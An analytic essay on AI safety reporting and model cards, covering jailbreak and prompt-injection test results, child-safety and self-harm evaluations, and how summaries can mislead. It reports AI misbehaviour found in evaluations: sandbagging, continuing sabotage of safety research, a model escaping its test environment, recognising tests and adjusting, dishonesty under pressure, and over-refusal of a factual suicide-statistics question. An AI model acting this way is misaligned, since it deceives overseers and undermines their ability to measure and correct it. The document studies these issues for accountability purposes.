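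A report should give the results of a test as well as the effort behind it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip searching automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. That is a large search, but to judge the safeguards, readers also need to know how many jailbreaks it found and what those jailbreaks could get the model to do.

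A report should give separate results for the model and for the safeguards around it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without the outer layer of safeguards, the model sometimes gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after the first limited release.

xAI published more precise figures on one safeguard, the filter that screens Grok 4.1's incoming requests. The filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the request included an attack designed to get past it. A determined user can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 67% of the time. Some of those requests would still fail because the model itself might refuse.

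Using the same tests from one model to the next also helps readers see when a model does worse than its predecessor. On a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, xAI reported that attackers succeeded at most 5% of the time against Grok 4.1. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 33%, but its short discussion of adversarial attacks does not explain the increase.

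### The fields in the Grok 4.1 card

This table compares what OpenAI published about TroubleshootingBench with what xAI published in the Grok 4.1 card about the Virology Capabilities Test:

| Field | GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench | Grok 4.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Troubleshooting complex virology procedures |
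| Number of questions | 156 | Not given; only questions without images |
| Version tested | Not given for this test | Thinking mode; checkpoint not given |
| Elicitation | General statement on prompting and supporting software | No methods given |
| Refusals | Not discussed for this test | Safeguards removed |
| Human baseline | 12 experts with PhDs; 80th percentile 36.4% | 22%, with a reference to earlier research |
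| Uncertainty | Not given in the text | Not given |
| Threshold | 36.4%, described as indicative | None |

xAI was clearer than OpenAI about refusals. On most other fields it gave less, and the gaps make its most striking result hard to interpret. Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the virology test, almost three times the human score of 22%. The human experts took the harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer. xAI called the test multiple-choice but did not specify the version, so part of the gap may come from an easier format. xAI did warn that the human scores probably understate what specialists can do in their own field, a caveat that points the same way.

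Missing test sizes also make scores hard to interpret. On a benchmark of mistakes in biological protocols, Grok 4 scored 47% and Grok 4.1 scored 37%. With 50 questions, a ten-point drop could easily be chance, while with 1,000 it would almost certainly be real. xAI didn't report the number of questions, so readers would have to look up the original benchmark and assume that xAI had used all of it.

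The card also contains a correction that other companies could copy. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that earlier cards had reported refusal results only for English prompts, although the test covered six languages. It published the new multilingual results and warned readers not to compare them directly with the old ones. xAI's cards have since grown from six pages for Grok 4.1 to about 40 for the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, SpaceXAI.

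### What to withhold, and how

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on the most critical steps of an attack, and on particular pathogens when that information is not widely known. Working jailbreaks could also help an attacker.

Most of the fields above, such as the number of questions, the experts' qualifications, the margin of error and the date of testing, would not help someone make a weapon. Companies also keep test questions private so that future models don't learn the answers in training. This is a good reason to withhold the full set, but Reed and colleagues argue that companies can publish one example and keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

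An example can be safe to print if the company removes the dangerous parts. STREAM's sample report includes a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the genetic target and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed plan and is of about average difficulty, and they can see how long a good answer is.

For anything more sensitive, STREAM recommends that the company give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The company then loses no marks for the omission. The value of this arrangement depends on how much the outside body saw and how independent it is, which is a matter for auditors. At a minimum, the statement should specify what the body examined, because readers can't tell how much a general endorsement covers.

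The GPT-5.5 card shows that a partial account can be useful. CAISI, the US testing centre, examined whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. The card reports that CAISI found no broad increase in such abilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusals, and that it had also received a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. Readers learn who tested the model, which versions they used and what they compared it with, but not how many scenarios there were. OpenAI did not indicate whether it left out that number for security reasons.

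The EU Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a full report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents a company from picking only flattering ones. The public gets a summary, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

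Companies also withhold details to protect trade secrets, such as the methods they use to improve a model's performance. This can be legitimate, but a report should not present a commercial reason as a safety one. If the report gives the reason for each omission, readers can accept a missing pathogen name and still object to a missing sample size.

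## What a report on everyday harms should contain

Tests for help with biological weapons try to predict events that have not happened. People already come to harm through chatbots and image generators, and a company can count these cases. The most useful figure is a rate, meaning the number of bad outcomes out of a stated number of conversations, images or users. Readers also need to know how serious the cases were, whom the company tested and in which languages, and what changed after launch. For five common harms, a useful disclosure would include:

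| Harm | Rate and denominator | What the severity scale should separate | Who and what to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Attempts that got past the safeguards, out of all the attempts the company detected | Invented children from real, identifiable ones | Text prompts and edits of uploaded photographs, in several languages |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Harmful replies per 1,000 conversations in which a user shows signs of risk | Passing thoughts from a plan | Adults and teenagers, in long conversations as well as single prompts |
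| Discrimination | The gap between groups on otherwise identical requests | An offensive stereotype from a lost job or loan | Each group, combinations of groups, and different languages and dialects |
| Privacy leaks | Personal records that testers extracted, out of those they tried to extract | A published address from a medical history | People in the training data as well as users |
| False medical or legal advice | Answers with at least one error, out of all answers checked | A wrong date from a dangerous dose or a missed court deadline | Questions from the public and from professionals, under different countries' laws |

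### Two kinds of rate

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking. The Decoder calculated that with roughly 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates were rough and that the groups overlapped.

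These figures have a clear denominator, but they count people in distress rather than harmful replies. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week, and at 0.1% it would be 1,200. Readers need the rate of harmful replies to judge the product.

A report should also define precisely what the company counted. The Decoder describes OpenAI's 0.15% as users with indicators of suicide or self-harm, while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes them as users who express suicidal intent. Clinicians treat these as different levels of risk and use tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to distinguish a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts, a plan or an attempt. A company could report its figures on the same scale.

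Before launch, a company can't measure harm among users, so it tests the model on difficult examples. OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly. In its GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI described these tests as closer to a "worst case" and explained that measurements of live use capture how common a problem is. So a score of 90% on such a test doesn't mean one user in ten gets a harmful reply. A company should publish both results, because the test shows whether a new model handles hard cases better than the last one, and the live figure shows how many people are affected.

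### Sexual images of children

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse in the United States, received more than 440,000 reports related to AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. Part of the increase may come from companies looking harder for this material, but the problem is clearly large.

In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked what the makers of image and video generators disclose about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They chose 14 widely used generators from popular rankings, looked for a public model card or system card for each, and recorded whether the card reported any test concerning children, explicit content in general, or CSAM.

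| Generators | Card | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, Sora 2 | Yes | Children, explicit content and CSAM |
| DALL-E 3 | Yes | Explicit content only |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | Yes | None of the three |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No | No card to check |

Nine of the 14 had a card, and two reported a child-safety test. Both come from OpenAI, as does DALL-E 3. Kale and colleagues warn that a company may have safeguards it has not documented, so the audit measures only disclosure. Even so, a parent, school or regulator comparing these products would have had almost no information to use.

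Companies have one good reason to report less about AI-generated child sexual abuse images than about other harms. In the United States it is illegal to generate these images even to test a model, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject, and they cannot publish a direct failure rate from their own tests. They can still report how their models handle adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, how many attempts they detected and blocked after launch, and how many cases they reported to the authorities.

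A developer can also disclose whether it removed abuse images from its training data, though removing them is weak evidence of safety. Kale and colleagues trained a model on pictures of blonde people without glasses and non-blonde people with glasses, and the model could then produce pictures of blonde people with glasses. Models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained without abuse images may still be able to produce them.

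Publishing too much detail could help offenders choose the least protected model. This is a reason to publish the methods and the overall result but send the specific weaknesses to a child-protection hotline.

Child safety also involves what children tell a model. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of child-safety frameworks, found no category for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. Even in KORA, a framework developed by more than 30 child-safety experts, the category for harm at home only restricts what the model may say. Companies that follow these frameworks could report excellent scores without measuring whether their chatbot recognises a child asking for help.

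### Self-harm and long conversations

A report should include results from extended conversations as well as single prompts. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it first scored one reply to each difficult prompt about self-harm. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided unsafe replies 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI then used simulated users who kept talking and adapted to the model's answers. In these conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 96.7% with the old model to 90.1% with the new one, so unsafe replies became three times as common.

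OpenAI disclosed that this decline was statistically significant. It also reported that it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. This is a good disclosure because readers can see both results and know that they conflict. If OpenAI had published only the single-reply scores, the two models would have looked equally safe.

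*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a known problem across the industry. A person in crisis may reveal the danger over many messages that each look harmless.

OpenAI's metric counts only replies that break the company's rules, so a chatbot that gave a hotline number and ended the conversation would score perfectly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a study in which Santos and colleagues (2025) tested six models for five behaviours that mental health professionals recommend, including giving specific resources and inviting the person to keep talking. Few of the models consistently offered practical help or kept the conversation open.

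Refusing too much is also a failure. McBain and colleagues (2025) describe another study in which they found that Google's Gemini would not directly say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. A report should therefore give separate rates for harmful replies, unhelpful refusals and good support.

The August card also includes OpenAI's first separate results for users under 18. On difficult prompts about eating disorders, the share of safe replies rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant differences. A rise that large would be significant on a simple statistical test unless there were fewer than about 50 examples per model, but the card doesn't give the number. OpenAI's overview of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was even vaguer. It described the model as applying boundaries for under-18s "more consistently" and left the details to the full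 card.

A company that tested only in English should say so next to the score, because its safeguards may work less well for most of the people at risk. About 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. Saltz and Leibowicz focused on English and on American companies, and they acknowledge that their recommendations may not apply everywhere.

### The model and the product

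A user's risk depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that responses about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some ways, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It dealt with most of this by changing the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's website. A company that builds its own app on the model would have to write similar instructions itself. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than without them. When a report gives results both with and without such instructions, app makers can see how much protection they need to add.

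The difference is probably greatest for companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps and general chatbots in simulated suicidal crises under the same conditions. The apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial, compared with 5.0 for the general models. Grok 4.3 was in the most harmful group with the apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were clearly safer.

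*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) is a useful model for describing who took part in a test. Its researchers simulated users from groups at particular risk and collected 1,674 exchanges with Replika across 25 high-risk scenarios. Replika often mirrored or normalised statements about self-harm and food restriction instead of steering the user towards help. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, but readers know what the researchers tested.

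### Discrimination, privacy and false advice

A company can measure discrimination only by comparing groups, as the original proposal for model cards recommended. For example, it could give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and report how often the model's recommendation changes. Anthropic reports scores on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. The benchmark is easy to repeat, but a good score is weak evidence of how the model would rank real applicants.

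For privacy, the company should state what kind of personal data its testers looked for, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It should also report leaks from the product, such as one user's conversation appearing to another, because tests of the model alone would miss them.

OpenAI measures false advice by both the share of individual claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If 2% of claims are wrong and an answer contains 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A patient reading the answer needs the 33% figure, though the 2% figure makes the model look much safer.

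In the August update, OpenAI reported that Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on a set of medical, legal and financial prompts that were harder than usual, with another AI model with web access marking the answers. The text of the card doesn't give the starting error rate or separate serious errors from trivial ones. A hospital or law firm would learn much more from a sample checked by doctors and lawyers, with each error graded by its likely consequence.

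### What developers report and what outsiders find

Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* checked its 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 kinds of information and marked each as detailed, mentioned only in general terms, or absent. It reports that several important categories appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but of the figures it gives, only interpretability (how well people can understand the model's workings) is that low, at about 20%. Bias and out-of-scope uses each appeared in about 60%, but cards often treated bias as superficially as they did safety.

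The team also scored public documentation for 50 models, including those of leading companies, using an automated system in which three language models voted on each item. Deception, false statements and child safety were each worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on false statements and 116 on child safety. The system may have missed some documents, and it measures only how complete the documentation is. But the 58% loss on child safety fits the gap that Kale and colleagues found among image generators.

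Outside researchers fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them independent. The comparison covers bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental effects, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers scored each report or source for detail, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

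The gap partly comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on each topic, so a study was usually included because it covered the topic, while a developer scored zero on every topic it left out. The comparison still shows that detailed reporting is possible.

The average score for environmental reporting in developers' own reports fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Some quarters include only a few models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared the same companies over time. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. Across all companies, though, the bias score recovered in the last quarter of the study, so the decline in bias reporting is less certain.

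The team also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies avoid environmental reporting because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the answers are consistent with the falling scores.

Anyone can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid the people who labelled disturbing material. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned this labour, and outside researchers had published almost nothing on it. Mandatory disclosure would add the most on these subjects, because outsiders cannot get the information themselves.

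### Reporting after launch

A launch document cannot include all this evidence because some of it doesn't exist yet. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it noted that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gave results from new tests. In difficult conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, the August version avoided unsafe replies only 27.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for an updated version. People had been using the August version for weeks before OpenAI could measure the problem, so readers of the original card could not have known its size.

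Products also change quickly. OpenAI updated the main ChatGPT model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. A company's tests change too, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards. The best solution is to run earlier models through the current tests and print the results side by side, as OpenAI did in the addendum and in August.

A regular report, perhaps every three months, could add the rates of harm in actual use, which no company has at launch. A dated list of changes also helps. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a fuller account of limitations, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

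People other than the original developer may modify an open-weight model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that covers self-harm, child safety and medical content. Developers would also record whether they repeated their safety tests after further training.

Incident reports would add details that averages leave out. Each should describe what happened, how serious it was, which version was involved, how the company found out, and what it changed. Much of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from families' lawsuits. Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company with more users or better detection will report more.

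Privacy is the main obstacle, because conversations about suicide are among the most sensitive data a company holds. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's offices where company staff, clinicians and people with experience of suicide discussed these problems. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems by their own rules. They called for shared benchmarks and suggested that a trusted third party could hold the data and give researchers access.

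### Which harms should come first

The people who write a safety report have limited time, and there is a strong case for spending most of it on catastrophic risks. OpenAI could update GPT-5 within two months, but nobody could undo a pandemic. Even a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although nobody knows the true probability for AI. Outsiders can also study everyday harms by using the product, whereas usually only the company and its chosen testers can examine a version without refusal training.

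One of the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index criticised them for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly without discussing how they chose the risks, and called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the benchmarks and documented incidents its index relies on probably understate harms such as psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths.

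The deaths are the subject of lawsuits, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one of them. But the expert's complaint doesn't depend on every allegation being true. Safety frameworks set thresholds mainly for what a model can do. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user's despair may have no unusual abilities, so a company could follow its framework fully and never examine the danger. Another comment in the index makes a similar point, that suicide and psychosis may be cases where a model tries too hard to please its user.

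Reporting on everyday harms competes less with reporting on catastrophic risks than it seems to. One of Anthropic's system cards has about 18 pages on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, as well as chapters on severe risks. A company could reasonably focus on catastrophic risks at launch, when the decision is hardest to reverse, and cover everyday harms briefly, with a full report later. This works only if the company commits to dates for the later reports.

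The argument for putting catastrophe first is also weak for image and video generators, whose most serious known dangers are sexual abuse images and deception. The cards for six generators reported no tests related to children, explicit content or CSAM, so they omitted one of the main subjects a safety report on such a product should cover.

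## How a published document can still mislead

A company can publish its sample sizes, human baselines and thresholds and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how safe its model is. In most documented cases the company reported a real result, but either the result covered less than readers were likely to assume or the summary was more reassuring than the figures.

### The tested model and the one people use

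One model name can stand for several versions. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI gave safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". According to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about models after launch, these names refer to families of models. OpenAI's API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which one produced the scores. If an auditor repeats a test and gets a worse result, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed.

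GPT-5 is among the best-documented systems that *Silent Updates* examined, with a card of about 40 pages, and OpenAI could have closed this gap by printing a date. *Silent Updates* also notes that outsiders can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies governed the tested version, because the policies apply to the whole service, and that OpenAI's terms of use restrict benchmarking that involves competing systems.

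The filters around a model can also change what a score means. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a request to Fable touches on areas such as biology or cybersecurity, a filter can block it, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Developers who use the model directly get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

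*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how the fallback affected independent tests by Vals AI. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 answered questions that Fable 5 refused, and Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted the refused questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. The average across all of Vals AI's benchmarks fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Both science scores are correct, but the higher one partly measures Opus 4.8, so a developer who leaves the fallback off should expect a score closer to the lower one.

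Anthropic dealt with this better than most. It stated in the card that results came from the final versions unless otherwise noted, and it labelled each test by model, Fable or Mythos. It also disclosed exceptions, such as the UK AI Security Institute's testing of a pre-release checkpoint.

### Weak attempts to bring out a model's ability

Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In an early example, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argued that the testers had substantially under-elicited the model on at least one evaluation and probably on more. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and adds that the companies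 don't share enough for outsiders to tell how large the problem is.

A model might also hold back on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in 2,440 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5 on biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Another Claude model scored each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a cut-off. In two, the helpful-only version had to design DNA that would evade the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous sequences, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try very hard to do so. In six others, it considered refusing and then did the work.

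Anthropic concluded that this probably had little effect on its results, partly because several of its most important biology tests used harmless tasks that would give the model no reason to hesitate. That argument is reasonable, but the check depends largely on what the model wrote, so it could have missed cases where the model held back and left no written sign of it.

### Disclaimers in place of tests

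Cards for open-weight models often have a more basic fault. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 of the cards had any safety-specific content. A keyword search found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256 cards.

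A card can count toward those figures by containing a keyword, even if it reports no test. The researchers found that safety sections often rely on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw, and what kinds of attack weaken the safeguards. The warning is true of every language model, so no test could prove it wrong, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two models. If a developer instead reported that the model gave forbidden instructions in 40 out of 1,000 role-play attempts, anyone could download the model and check.

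Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, tried to measure how common unsupported claims are. The study rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, on a three-point scale:

| Claims | Well supported | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 28.1% |

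The remaining claims fell in between. Safety claims were the hardest of the three kinds to verify, even though they most need evidence. The sample is fairly small and is mostly Hugging Face cards, so these percentages can't be applied to the long system cards of the leading companies.

Model cards for open-weight models also tend to omit which older models were used in training. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, which may write training examples, supply answers for the new model to imitate, or grade its responses. The position paper calls this a "hidden heritage" problem because developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard way.

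A model card can mislead if it omits that the model was trained on an older model's output. A company that builds a product on the new model may assume that the model's developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, when it only learned to refuse by imitating the older model. The older model's output may also have contained benchmark questions, which would inflate the new model's scores even if nobody intended to cheat.

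The proposed remedy is a "safety card" that describes where a model came from before giving any benchmark results. The paper argues that people won't ignore these cards as they ignore other compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, because the readers of model cards are mostly technical people who will use the information. It has a weaker answer to the objection that developers choose what to reveal, and concedes that this limits self-reporting. A developer that trained on a rival's output in breach of the rival's terms, for example, has an obvious reason to leave that out. The paper's main suggestion is to back the cards with outside audits and checks by the platforms that host the models.

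The researchers also found almost no relation between how often people download a model and how much safety documentation it has. The developer mattered far more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

### Conclusions that the scores do not support

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 included real tests with strong results, but it was hard to see how its conclusion followed from them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed its High threshold. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* compared that statement with the report's four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human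 experts. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* concluded that these results seemed to show a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out.

OpenAI's conclusion may be defensible, since all four tests measured written knowledge and troubleshooting rather than laboratory work. But OpenAI didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores. Readers need to know what result would count as a warning if beating the experts doesn't.

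One of the experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 wrote that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". The expert also had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous abilities early enough to prevent serious harm.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later post by the reviewer who criticized the three companies' reports. This brings the conclusions closer to the scores, but it also means a misleading account of the safeguards would do more damage than before.

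A company can also make a close call and admit it, though readers may still disagree with the decision. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and so had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds. In the card's summary, it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

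### The summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The rest of that summary is less consistent. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Michael Riegler led the work at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula. The team assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

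Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

The more serious finding concerns results that got worse. Simula argues that Anthropic reported them quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card itself allows a check. The table sets Anthropic's executive summary beside the detailed results on the three subjects that Simula names:

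| Subject | Executive summary | Detailed results for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains hidden commands | Broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with the best result yet on an outside benchmark | In a browser without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded, against 5.9% for Mythos Preview and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Some regressions, largely dealt with by the instructions on Anthropic's website | 54% of responses were appropriate, against 70% for Mythos Preview |
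| Undermining research on AI safety | Not mentioned | The model continued sabotage already under way in 14% of cases, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8 |

Simula's criticism is strongest on prompt injection. Claude models had scored near the maximum on the summary's outside benchmark for several releases, so it could hardly reveal a decline. The summary left out Anthropic's much harder browser test, in which 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded with the safeguards in use at the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. It also left out that Anthropic then built new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and planned to introduce them across its products.

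The criticism is weaker on self-harm, because Anthropic did report a decline in the summary. The two scores also have margins of error of 14 and 13 points. If these are independent 95% intervals, the margin of error on the 16-point difference is √(14² + 13²), or about 19 points, so chance could explain the decline. However, Anthropic's own policy experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker in this area.

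The sabotage result needs more explanation than Simula gives it. Simula reports that the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older models. The figure comes from sessions in which testers wrote the first steps of the sabotage as if the model had taken them, then watched whether it continued. When the model started from the beginning, it never sabotaged the research. It was also less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research.

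The UK institute was unsure what the 14% meant for real use but called the increase noteworthy. If the model drifted into bad behaviour by some other route, it would be less likely to stop. Anthropic listed the result among its key findings about 100 pages into the card and described the tendency as not "fully novel or actively dangerous". The company didn't conceal the result, but few readers would have come across it.

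Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards them as a pattern across the leading companies. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors'.

Anthropic's next card, for Mythos 5.1, suggests that plainer reporting is possible. In its opening pages, Anthropic wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and described an incident in which the model escaped part of a test environment to read files outside.

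### Details that disappear

Readers of a single card can't see what the company has stopped reporting. Simula also read the earlier cards and found that Anthropic no longer disclosed certain details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data include questions from the tests later used to evaluate it. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Even after this change, Simula rated Anthropic's disclosure on contamination above OpenAI's and Google's.

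Dropping a result can be legitimate if the company explains why, because readers then know about the choice and can disagree with it. Earlier Anthropic cards included attacks in which users themselves try to mislead the model. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic noted that it had left these out because the section dealt with attacks by third parties.

Simula also complained about an omission that affected users. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and users got no notice when this happened. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the card, but the card was 319 pages long. AI researchers and other users found the passage and protested, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). The lack of notice could also have distorted outside testing, because researchers measuring Fable's skill at AI development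 could have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's true ability.

Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see a notice whenever Opus 4.8 took over a request, but Anthropic would keep restricting such requests, citing its terms of service and national security. The apology covered the hidden safeguard but not the way the company had summarised its results.

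On June 11, Anthropic also rewrote the card to describe the new safeguard, removing most of the original description from the current version. A list of changes at the front records this rewrite and a June 25 correction to the summary. For the 16 days before that correction, the summary had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", which was more cautious than the "very low" rating in the detailed analysis.

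### Models that recognise a test

A score can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 saw a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, queued for a machine to dispense. In its reasoning, the model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the evaluation. Its response therefore gives little indication of what it would do in a real pharmacy.

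Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured this tendency in several Chinese models in June 2026. It adapted a test from Anthropic that places a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the models scored as follows on evaluation awareness:

| Model | Developer | Score |
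|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The 60% figure for Kimi K2.6 may not mean what the headline suggests. The Next Web writes that the model recognised the scenario and adjusted its responses in a majority of cases. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the page for an event about the research, mentions only that the model showed awareness in 60% of test instances. A model can notice a test and still behave as it would anyway. To show that it changed its behaviour, researchers would have to compare its responses with those it gave in a version of the scenario it took to be real.

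The test also used dramatic, invented situations, which are probably easier to spot than an ordinary coding task, so the figure can't be applied to Kimi's other safety results. The Next Web does not give the number of trials. If Neo Research ran each model 100 times, the gap between Kimi and GLM would be too large to attribute to chance, but with 20 runs each, chance could easily explain it.

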